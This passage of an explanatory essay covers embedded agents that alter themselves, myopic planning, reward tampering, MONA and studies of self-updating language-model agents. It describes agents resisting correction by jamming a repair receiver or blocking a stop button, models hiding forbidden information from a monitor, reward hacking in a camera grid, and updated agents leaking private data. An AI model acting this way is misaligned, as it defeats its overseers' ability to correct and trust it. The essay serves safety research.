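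Another assumption is that the agent's self-model is accurate about actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose the agent in the switch example can collect 6 points immediately instead of pressing. Its self-model gives a 50 percent chance that it would follow a first press with a second, which is worth 10 points, so it values the first press at 5 and takes the 6 every time. It would certainly press again, but because it never makes the first press, its self-model may never be corrected. The agent then keeps earning 6 points when it could earn 10.

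The proof excludes such cases by assuming the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, an untried action must not leave the agent much further from the best achievable value than it already is. In one round of this example, the predicted shortfall is 4 points if the agent takes the 6, but 5 points once it has pressed the switch, and that increase is too large to meet the condition. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it except in exotic cases, perhaps because a good self-model would predict the second press from the agent's other choices. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to learn an accurate model of the world.

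A stronger result is that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally in every environment on its list if some policy can do so. This result requires a further assumption about the self-model, and Catt and colleagues had not yet found an interesting set of environments and policies that satisfies all the requirements.

The setting assumes that the agent always chooses its actions by the same rule, "take the action with the highest Q", and that nothing it does can replace that rule. This assumption matters most for self-corruption because the theorem doesn't cover an agent that installs a patch and then follows a different rule. The theorem's limit, AIXI, isn't reassuring either, because it would assume that it will go on choosing well after the patch and would score the patch at +5.

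### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its own actions and about the environment only from what it observes. In the model by Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is instead a whole "universe" that specifies both how the agent acts and how the environment responds. A single observation can therefore change the agent's beliefs about both.

The simplest version evaluates one action and adds a terminal value for the future that its self-model predicts, including its own later learning. A more general version searches over k actions before adding the terminal value. The agent gives every possible history a nonzero probability to avoid the zero-divided-by-zero problem. If it also gives a nonzero probability to the true universe, including itself, its predictions become accurate along the path it actually follows.

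The last requirement, that an agent's hypotheses include its own behavior, is hard to meet. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that also uses one model to predict both actions and observations. Its own behavior is too complex to be among its hypotheses, and it fails to learn some sequences. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, or a similar device of their own, to construct sets of universes that include their agents. Like AIXI, these agents are ideals that no computer could run exactly.

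### Letting the environment decide the next policy

An earlier approach moves the agent's program into the environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't recognize that something could alter its computer or memory. In their first model, the agent proposes its next policy and the environment returns the policy that will actually run. For example, a robot might propose to keep its program while a technician installs an update. Unlike AIXI, the robot could in principle predict the update.

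Their second model has the environment carry out the agent's computations too. If "past" is the sequence of states the agent has been in and "next" is its next state, the value is

V(past) = E[ γ_t·u(past, next) + V(past, next) ]

Here γ_t is the weight given to step t, and u is a utility function that stays fixed whatever happens to the agent. One example uses a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 at each step that the heart survives. The agent's program may contain no description of this goal, but any change that leads to the heart's destruction still counts as a loss under the formula.

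The formula ranks starting programs but doesn't explain how a running agent should predict its own changes. Orseau and Ring say that real choice belongs to whoever writes the first program. *Embedded Agency* objects that this describes an extremely intelligent designer looking at the world from outside, whereas an embedded agent has to reason from inside it.

### The 15 percent threshold

A self-model helps the warehouse robot only if it gives enough weight to the possibility of corruption. Let p be the probability that the patch will replace the robot's goal. The patch brings 5 points for certain and costs 34 if it corrupts the robot, so its score is

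5 − 34·p

The robot should refuse the patch unless p is below 5/34, or about 15 percent. Self-AIXI's formula gives exactly this score if its candidate policies are "always sorts parcels", with weight 1 − p, and "sorts parcels until patched, then keeps the battery full", with weight p.

Searching further ahead can make the result worse. In the k-step method of Meulemans and colleagues, the agent chooses the first k actions itself and uses its self-model only for the later ones. It also treats the actions in an imagined plan as evidence about what kind of agent it is. A corrupted robot would first go to the charger at step 4. If the plan has the robot sorting parcels at step 4, the robot takes that imagined choice as ruling out corruption and no longer predicts the loss.

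| Chance of corruption | Score with a search of 1 to 3 steps | Score with a search of 4 or more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.7 | +5 |
| 10% | +1.6 | +5 |
| 30% | −5.2 | +5 |
| 90% | −25.6 | +5 |

A robot that searches four steps ahead would still install the patch even if it were 90 percent sure that the patch would corrupt it. This assumes that a corrupted robot would certainly go to the charger at step 4. The robot can avoid the error by treating corruption as something the environment does to it, as in the first model of Orseau and Ring. The search then can't choose the action at step 4 for a robot that will no longer be following the plan.

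### Why past conduct says so little

Suppose the robot has never installed a patch like this one. How it estimates p then depends on how its self-model generalizes.

A simple self-model might count how often the robot has abandoned its goal. After n shifts without a change, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the robot abandons its goal on the next shift at 1/(n + 2). After five ordinary shifts the estimate is 14 percent, already low enough for the robot to accept the patch, and after a thousand it is 0.1 percent. This estimate mistakenly treats the first patched shift as another ordinary shift.

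Self-AIXI wouldn't make this mistake if both candidate policies were on its list. The two policies predict the same behavior as long as there is no patch, so a thousand ordinary shifts leave their relative weights unchanged. The robot's choice therefore depends on its prior, meaning the weights it starts with. It refuses if it starts with p at 30 percent and accepts if it starts with p at 1 percent.

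The usual prior in this theory favors simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the exception "until patched" takes two extra bits, the corruption hypothesis gets one-quarter the weight of the no-change hypothesis, so p is 20 percent and the robot refuses the patch. With three extra bits, p is 11 percent and the robot accepts it. Almost any realistic description of the exception would need more than three bits, so a prior that favors simplicity can lead the robot to accept the patch.

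This could reverse if the hypotheses described the robot as doing whatever its installed software specifies. Corruption would then no longer be an exception, because it would follow from that general rule and the contents of the patch. A robot that can read the patch and see that it replaces the goal should then put p close to 100 percent.

### Evidence that could correct the estimate

The robot can get evidence about the patch from other robots. Suppose it gives a 5 percent chance that the patch is harmful to its model. A harmful patch would have a 90 percent chance of corrupting each robot of that model, making it neglect parcels for the charger. After a harmless patch, a robot would still have a 1 percent chance of behaving that way for some other reason. The robot's own risk of corruption is about 5 percent, so it would accept the patch. If it sees one patched robot of the same model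 start neglecting parcels for the charger, its estimate of its own risk rises to about 74 percent and it refuses.

Self-AIXI can't use this evidence to revise its self-model, because it updates its beliefs about its policy only from its own actions. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can, because they can learn that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations. Meulemans and colleagues emphasize that such agents can use their self-model to predict how others will act in new situations. The agents can also use others' behavior to predict their own.

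A trial on a copy of the robot would help too, but only if it lasts long enough. The patched robot behaves normally for three steps, so a three-step trial would not change a 30 percent estimate of corruption. Suppose a longer trial would reveal corruption, if present, 90 percent of the time. If the copy still sorts parcels normally, the estimate falls to about 4 percent and the robot can reasonably accept the patch.

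If the robot has to learn from its own first patch, it may learn too late. Meulemans and colleagues cite a theorem that limits an agent's total prediction error over its whole life to log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true universe. If w is 1 percent, the limit is log 100, which is the penalty for having given a 1 percent chance to something that happened. The theorem therefore allows one surprise of that size. The robot's self-model would soon become accurate after that surprise, but by then the robot would already have a different goal.

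An estimate that is too high can last even longer. A robot that wrongly puts p at 20 percent refuses a harmless patch, and so never learns that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues call extreme versions of this problem dogmatic beliefs. They think embedded agents may be more prone to them because these agents can take any departure from their usual behavior as a sign that they live in a bad universe. Deliberate exploration, which for the robot would mean installing patches to find out what they do, can correct such beliefs, but it can also permanently disable the agent.

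## Planners made short-sighted on purpose

The warehouse robot installs a harmful patch because its plan leaves out what the patch will do to the robot itself. Some researchers want planners to leave such effects out, because an agent that ignores its distant future has less reason to scheme for that future or to resist correction. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme example of an agent that imitates a human and has a discount factor of 0. This agent would never give the human a simple plan just to make the human easier to imitate later.

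### Planning N steps and acting forever

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes giving an agent a deliberately inaccurate model of its future. His first example is an agent with a short time horizon. It acts indefinitely but uses receding-horizon planning over only N steps, with a world model learned from its records and no terminal value. Holtman wants the cutoff for safety, whereas other designers accept one to save computing time.

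He claims three advantages. The agent never works to gain new capabilities whose benefits come only after more than N steps, so its overseers have fewer long-term purposes to look for in its actions. A mistake in how the reward function values events in the far future does no immediate harm. And if the agent came into open conflict with people, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

An agent with a short horizon can still acquire a capability that becomes dangerous later, if acquiring it increases reward within N steps. Far-off events also come within N steps eventually, so the second advantage only gives people time to correct the reward function. Holtman argues that a powerful agent needs several safety mechanisms at once, not just a short horizon.

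The agent also has no self-model. Holtman notes that an agent could learn to predict its own choices from its records, but none of his designs use such predictions in planning.

### Correction and corruption in the same plan

Suppose the warehouse robot has been putting parcels on the wrong trucks, and its operators send it a crude repair. The robot will receive the repair unless it uses its first step to jam the receiver, which loses it 1 point of sorting. Measured by the robot's present goal, the repair would lose it 2 points per step from step 4 to step 20, or 34 points in total. Jamming therefore gains the robot 34 − 1 = 33 points.

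The table compares this choice with the harmful battery patch, which gains 5 points immediately but loses 2 per step from step 4. The planners in the first five rows correctly predict the altered robot up to their cutoff.

| Planner | Score for jamming | Score for the patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | −1 | +5 | Allows the repair, installs the patch |
| 4 steps | +1 | +3 | Blocks the repair, installs the patch |
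| 5 steps | +3 | +1 | Blocks the repair, installs the patch |
| 6 steps | +5 | −1 | Blocks the repair, refuses the patch |
| 20 steps | +33 | −29 | Blocks the repair, refuses the patch |
| 20 steps, present policy held fixed | −1 | +5 | Allows the repair, installs the patch |

The operators want a robot that allows the repair and refuses the patch, but no horizon produces one. Horizons of 4 and 5 steps give the worst combination, because the robot looks far enough ahead to resist the repair but not far enough to refuse the patch.

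An H-step planner counts 2·(H − 3) points of later loss from either change. It allows the repair if that loss is smaller than the penalty for jamming, and it refuses the patch if the loss is larger than the patch's immediate gain. It can do both only if the jamming penalty is larger than the patch's gain. If the penalty were 7 points instead of 1, a 6-step planner would get both choices right. But the sizes of the penalty and the gain don't depend on which change is a correction and which is damage.

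The 3-step robot's tolerance also depends on timing. Its short horizon stops it from preparing early to resist, but it may still resist at the last moment. If the operators scheduled the repair for step 3 and the robot could still jam the receiver at step 2, its new plan would cover steps 2 to 4 and include the first 2 points of loss, so it would give up 1 point to avoid that loss.

### Judging by the present reward function

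The planner in the bottom row of the table allows the repair for a different reason. It plans for the whole shift but assumes that nothing will change how it chooses. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyze agents of this kind in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

In their model, a user can update an agent's reward function while the agent is acting, and the agent can interfere with it. S_t is the situation at step t, and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that step. At step k, a standard agent maximizes the sum of

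R(S_t; Θ_t)

over the steps to come. It therefore gains by installing a reward function that pays more. The proposed alternative is to maximize the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k)

so that the agent judges the whole future by the reward function it has now. A more generous reward function at a later step then adds nothing to the score.

Such an agent can either consider that its later selves may pursue something else, like the realistic agents in the chess example, or ignore this, like the ignorant ones.

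Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the agent starts with a reward function that gives reward for rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | Behavior | What it gathers |
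|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by present rewards, considers change | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Judges by present rewards, ignores change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches | Diamonds |

The third agent does what the designers want, but it doesn't seek the correction. If the user stood far from its route, it would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks.

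The argument that the third agent is indifferent to its later reward function uses a causal diagram. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it counts. In the third agent's plan, no such chain runs through the later reward function, because the plan uses the present reward function both to choose later actions and to score them.

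This assumes that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the later reward function itself, and that the reward function does not directly affect the world. The second assumption fails if other people can see the agent's reward function and respond to it, as in Omohundro's revenge example. If the agent considers the change, later reward functions must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might modify its reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

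Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

They also describe an agent that anticipates updates without resisting them. It treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's updates as evidence about it. In the grid, such an agent would go to the user as soon as possible. But the designers must specify in advance how the user's behavior reveals what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also value information too highly and, for instance, interrogate the user by force.

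### What an indifferent planner can still damage

Holtman builds a similar agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function. The agent simulates every later step using the reward function it currently reads from the terminal, so it gains nothing by entering a function that gives an enormous reward or by guarding the terminal against people.

But the agent is indifferent only to the terminal's signal, not to the terminal as a physical object. An agent that makes paperclips might take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of metal.

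The simulation can also mispredict what people will do, because the simulated people have a terminal that doesn't work. In simulator runs that Holtman cites, they end up physically attacking the agent because they can't correct it. The real agent might then prepare for an attack that people with a working terminal have no reason to make.

Another of his agents ignores its stop button in the same way, but it could still have an indirect reason to block the button. Suppose it considers threatening people until they help it make paperclips. It may predict that the threat will work better if they can't reach the button. It would then block the button because of how it expects people to respond, even though its simulation assumes that pressing the button has no effect on the agent.

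The planner may be just as careless with its own computer. It has an incentive to protect the signals that reach the computer and the commands that leave it, but little incentive to protect the parts in between. It might move some of those parts to reach the incoming signals and crash the machine. Holtman proposes alarm sensors around the computer and a limit on reward per step. If the limit caps the gain from tampering at B points, a penalty of 200·B for setting off the sensors is enough to deter an agent that expects to avoid detection 99 percent of the time, because the expected penalty is 1 percent of 200·B, or 2·B.

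These sensors make the planner avoid certain damage without needing a self-model, because the designers have attached an immediate penalty to that damage. However, they detect physical intrusion, so a harmful software patch wouldn't trigger them.

### Training on one step and an overseer's judgment

A short horizon can also apply to learning instead of planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. For each action a in situation s, the training rewards only

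r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The rewards of later steps never feed back into the training of earlier ones. The trained agent may still carry out long plans, but the encouragement to do so comes from the overseer's foresight and not from results.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. The two training methods they compared used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

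In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order, so its program could return the input unchanged. This model earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward during training and did better on the separate tests.

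The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first summarized an application without mentioning nationality, and a monitor checked the summary. The model then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

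The model given ordinary training exceeded that score without alerting the monitor. It had learned to write warmer summaries for Welsh applicants than for English ones with the same finances, and then to base its decisions on the tone of the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the change had no effect on its score.

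The third environment is a grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. In results released with the paper, ordinary training of a neural network produced an agent that cheated 91.5 percent of the time. An agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. MONA also retrained an agent that always cheated at first, which suggests that the method removes the incentive to cheat rather than just keeping the agent from discovering how.

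### How approval could separate the two choices

None of these experiments let an agent alter itself, but the warehouse robot shows how approval could help. An overseer who knows that the battery patch will lose the robot 34 points can give the patch an approval of −34. The patch then scores 5 − 34 = −29, and the robot learns in training to refuse it. The same overseer wants the repair and gives no approval for jamming the receiver, so jamming scores −1 and the robot learns to allow the repair. Because the overseer distinguishes correction from damage, approval produces both results, which no planning horizon could do.

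The robot's safety is limited by the overseer's foresight. If the overseer doesn't notice that the patch changes the robot's goal, the patch scores +5 and the robot learns to install it in training. The approval doesn't have to be exact, but it must be below −5.

Approval acts like a terminal value at the end of a one-step plan, and it also depends on an assumption about later behavior. Farquhar and colleagues consider approval that equals the value of letting an expert take over after the agent's action. They prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best action to take before the expert's policy takes over. In reality the agent will keep control, so this guarantee rests on a deliberate mismatch between the policy assumed in the approval and the policy that will be followed.

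MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. An agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action, and the programming model could pass its tests by copying the expected answers into its program. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control what happens after its present step. The proof covers only incentives, and they stress that the agent could still pursue a longer scheme for some other reason, such as a goal it acquired before MONA training.

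MONA's protection fails if the overseer's approval depends on results. In one loan experiment, the overseer judged each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the outcome. The trained model soon learned again to reveal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to the tone. If an overseer watches the whole episode and scores each action by the final result, MONA becomes ordinary training.

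### The cost in performance

An agent trained this way is unlikely to discover good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder. An agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less of the measured reward than one trained the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose misbehavior developers could usually detect and fix. They intend it for much more capable systems.

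Designers can trade safety for performance by training the agent to optimize over more than one step. In the camera grid, a longer horizon made cheating more likely. But with random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

More foresight doesn't always improve an agent's total reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that counts only the next reward earns 91 points, and an agent that counts the next two loses 91. Rewards of 1, 0 and 90 on one path and 0, 9 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The one-step agent takes the first path because 1 is more than 0, and the two-step agent takes the second because 0 + 9 is more than 1 + 0. A short-sighted agent can also start on a long harmful strategy by accident if the first steps are rewarded.

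The approval in the camera grid came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that policy with two simple learned classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behavior and the other the chance of cheating, and used the difference between the two estimates as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time.

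We can learn little about safety from this result, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one.

### Whether short-sightedness lasts

Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency* discusses agents that pursue their goals through only some of the ways they could influence the world, such as a short-sighted agent or one that respects its off switch. Demski had long expected attempts to build such agents to fail, because an agent that uses every available influence can outperform one that doesn't. Any process that selects for performance should therefore favor agents that use all their influence.

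Demski also gives a reason the pressure may be weaker than this suggests. Suppose a neural network could answer one question slightly worse to make a later question much easier. Standard training on separate questions would weaken the parts of the network that caused the worse answer. The later success would reinforce whichever parts answered the easy question, including parts that had nothing to do with the manipulation. He concludes that learning processes tend to produce short-sighted behavior by default, because they usually assign credit one episode at a time.

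This reply concerns what the training rewards, but a network might develop goals of its own. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai objects that a capable network could come to care about the recorded error itself and tamper with the computer that stores it. Another commenter replies that training would more likely produce simpler goals, which don't require a detailed model of that computer.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* cites 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues showing that a discount factor of 0 doesn't fully remove long-range incentives. An outer loop can restore them when it trains many agents side by side, periodically compares their results, and replaces the worst with copies of the best.

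For example, suppose a company trains a hundred warehouse robots on immediate reward alone, and a few of them jam their receivers by chance. The inner training discourages this, because a robot loses 1 point by jamming. But if the outer loop scores each robot on the original goal over a whole shift, the robots that jammed finish 33 points ahead and the loop copies them. Blocking repairs then spreads through the population, even though no robot plans beyond the present step. The same loop would remove robots that install the battery patch, since they finish 29 points behind. A company creates a similar pressure when it tests several finished models on long tasks and keeps the best one.

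Krueger and colleagues suggest moving the agents between environments during training, so that an agent doesn't benefit from changes it made to its surroundings. That wouldn't help in this example, because the repair changes the robot and not the warehouse. A robot that blocked the repair would keep its original goal, and its advantage, wherever it worked.

A short horizon may also limit how much an AI system changes the people it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which a person's reward function can change from step to step and the system's actions can influence the change. The designers must decide whether to judge the outcome by the person's earlier preferences, later ones or some combination. Carroll and colleagues compare eight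 definitions of good behavior and find that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

They conclude that a shorter horizon can reduce unwanted influence, but only partly. We can see why by reading the warehouse numbers as clicks on a news site. Suppose a dull series of articles loses 1 click now but gradually makes a reader more partisan, which brings 2 extra clicks per step from step 4. A system that looks three steps ahead won't recommend the series. But if an outrageous video brings 5 extra clicks at once and has the same effect on the reader, the system will recommend it and change the reader's preferences without having planned to.

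## Language-model agents that update themselves

A language-model agent can change itself in the same unplanned way. Many of these agents save notes on past tasks, rewrite their own instructions, write tools for later use, or train on data they generated. The changes persist into later tasks, and the agent usually keeps them because they helped with the tasks it had at the time.

### Selection as a short horizon

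A typical updating process has five steps:

1. The agent works on some tasks and receives feedback.
2. A language model, often the agent's own, proposes a change, such as a new rule in the agent's instructions.
3. The changed agent works on a set of test tasks.
4. If its score is higher than before, the change stays.
5. The next round starts from the changed agent.

This process ranks changes the way a planner with a cutoff would, even though no part of it has to predict the future. A change gets credit only for what it adds to the score before the test ends. The warehouse robot's battery patch would pass a three-step test but fail a six-step one.

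The process has two advantages over the planners that accepted the patch. The test runs the changed agent, so it measures the agent's actual behavior for as long as the test lasts, and the people who designed the test still have the original goal. A second test at steps 4 to 6 would therefore reveal the patch's harm, and the robot could go back to its old software if someone had kept a copy.

Selection can remove harmful behavior when the harm lowers the score. In the whisky game, for example, language models rewrote their rules after losing the gold. But many agents skip the test and save whatever earned good feedback, so the cutoff is the end of the task. Tests can also leave out whole kinds of task. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent that revised its workflow to handle complex tasks became worse at simple ones it had already mastered. A longer test wouldn't have caught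 this if it contained only complex tasks.

### Old scores under new rules

A test result can also go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs to make them cheaper to run. Each program checks a user's permission before acting. One way to save money is to store the result of this check and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changes.

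The edit is safe under the original rules. The researchers then added delegated permission, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. The edited program keeps acting for users who have lost their permission. The original program still behaves correctly because it checks every time.

The edited programs had passed all the original tests. In one experiment, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe under the new rules. Another experiment followed 48 editing histories in existing self-improvement software, which keeps an archive of past programs and their scores. In 22 histories, selecting by the old scores kept an unsafe program in use, although the archive also contained a correct one. After the researchers updated the scores, none of the 48 selected programs was unsafe on the main tests, but 3 were unsafe on new combinations of events.

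The edit removed a safety margin that had no effect on the score until the rules later changed, so a longer test under the old rules wouldn't have helped. The battery patch was different because its downside was already certain when the robot installed it.

A system that detects a failure may still leave the failing program running if all the proposed replacements fail too. Recovery also depends on whether the model next edits the failed program or the original. Zhang and colleagues tried both on the same 42 failed programs. After six rounds, 14 were still unsafe when models edited the failed version, compared with 1 when they edited the original.

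The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the growth of an agent's tools as an irreversible ratchet, because selection almost never favors giving up a useful capability. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this growth can be reversed if the system retests its programs and can return to an earlier one. With full testing throughout, the final programs in their main study were all correct and still cost over 43 percent less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of the tests.

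### Four kinds of update

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks for harmful side effects in four kinds of update: training the model's weights, adding to the agent's memory, creating or adopting tools, and rearranging the workflow, which is the series of model calls that produces an answer.

Weight updates from training on self-generated tasks made every tested model less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two runs of 200 training steps. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before the updates.

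In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved software problems over three rounds and summarized the strategies that worked. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search improved how an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming exercises over 20 rounds. The researchers then asked both agents to write malicious code.

| Update | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After mitigation |
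|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refuses | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produces harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refuses | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produces harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The mitigations were short instructions, one for the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and the other for the workflow to consider safety when combining answers. Each recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals.

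The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and chose the best, but when the request was for malicious software, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. The cause of the memory result is less clear. The agent had no memory text in the "before" condition, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the saved strategies from the effect of adding a lot of text about coding.

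In another memory experiment, the researchers gave seven models records of past cases and the ratings that users had left. One medical agent with a history of high ratings for reassurance recommended deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. With the records, the models acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and without them they never did. The instruction about references lowered the average to 51.4 percent. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, but in one simulation a customer-service agent built up its own. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to offer refunds too freely.

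Tools were often insecure as well. Eight models each wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a riskier one, and on average they behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of the 25 cases. The test had no comparison group that wrote a new tool for the second task, so it shows that agents write and reuse insecure code, but not that reuse makes them less safe. The agents also rarely rejected outside software with hidden malicious code. The best model rejected it 7 percent of the time, and 69 percent of the time when its instructions told it to check for danger.

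### Comparison with an agent that doesn't update

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison by pairing each updating agent with one that couldn't update. The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent works through five ordinary tasks and may revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools. It then works through five more tasks that test its safety, with updating turned off.

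For example, a user may complain that an answer was incomplete, and the agent may then add a rule to include every relevant detail. The rule helps with the next few tasks but later leads the agent to send private access information to someone who doesn't need it.

Across Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the updating agents completed 47.2 percent of the test tasks and the others completed 35.7 percent. The updating agents also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the others had no safety failures. The safety figures exaggerate the difference because an automatic search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the updating agent failed. Over all the versions that the search tried, the updating agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the others in 833 (24 percent). Even this gap may be too large, since the search was designed to find such cases.

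Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning before the model responds. For Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 harmless ones. It caught about 90 percent of the harm from changed instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of the harm from changed tools. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, so the agent's reasoning could look harmless while the tool exposed those details.

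Some of the harm that updates carry forward comes from outside the agent. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save procedures as reusable "skills". In one example, a user asks for a script that sends confidential settings to an outside address, and the agent saves the script as its standard setup. In a later session, another user asks for the standard setup and gets the same leak.

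The agents caused harm in 13.1 percent of harmless later tasks, averaged over the tested combinations of agents and updating methods. When the researchers replaced the earlier malicious tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5 percent. In one group, checking skills when an agent saves and retrieves them reduced harm from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but it also reduced completion of later tasks from 53.3 to 40.7 percent. With a version that tried to preserve the useful parts of each skill, agents caused harm in 5.3 percent of tasks and completed 52.0 percent. All these agents used the same language model, so the rates may differ for other models.

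### Goal drift over long tasks

An agent can also change without deliberately saving anything, because a language model reads the record of its earlier actions before choosing the next one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a stock-trading simulation to measure goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. The agent invests for a fictional firm, one quarter at a time, and must either maximize profits or minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. News articles and emails put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but none contains an order to switch.

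If an agent puts 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60 percent with it, its drift score is 0.2. Four models given a simple statement of the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure. Telling them to completely ignore emissions almost eliminated the drift.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily before returning to its main goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with temporary phases of 64 quarters. However, it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks.

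To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's responses with nonsense, the drift increased with the number of nonsense responses. They infer that the agents imitate the pattern of their earlier responses, though most of the correlations behind this inference weren't statistically significant.

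If they are right, every trade slightly modifies the agent that will make the next one. A plan to pursue profits for 64 quarters and then switch would rely on a later self that those quarters had changed. But the researchers imposed this plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would have foreseen the problem.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. They ran each model ten times through 30 quarters of pressure, and all except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. They then had each model take over for ten quarters from a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the models took over from the same run, so the results may partly reflect that run's history.

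An agent's record of its own past actions can have a similar effect by interfering with a correction. After agents had pursued profits for 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues instructed them to minimize emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

### Changed behavior and changed preferences

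Most results on self-updating agents concern behavior. An agent that reuses an insecure tool may still be pursuing the task its user gave it, and the permission-checking programs have no preferences to change. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests may care less about avoiding harm, or it may only have become worse at recognizing it. The customer-service agent comes closer to a preference shift, because it acted as if it wanted high ratings more than to serve the business. But it may have kept its goal and learned a bad way to pursue it.

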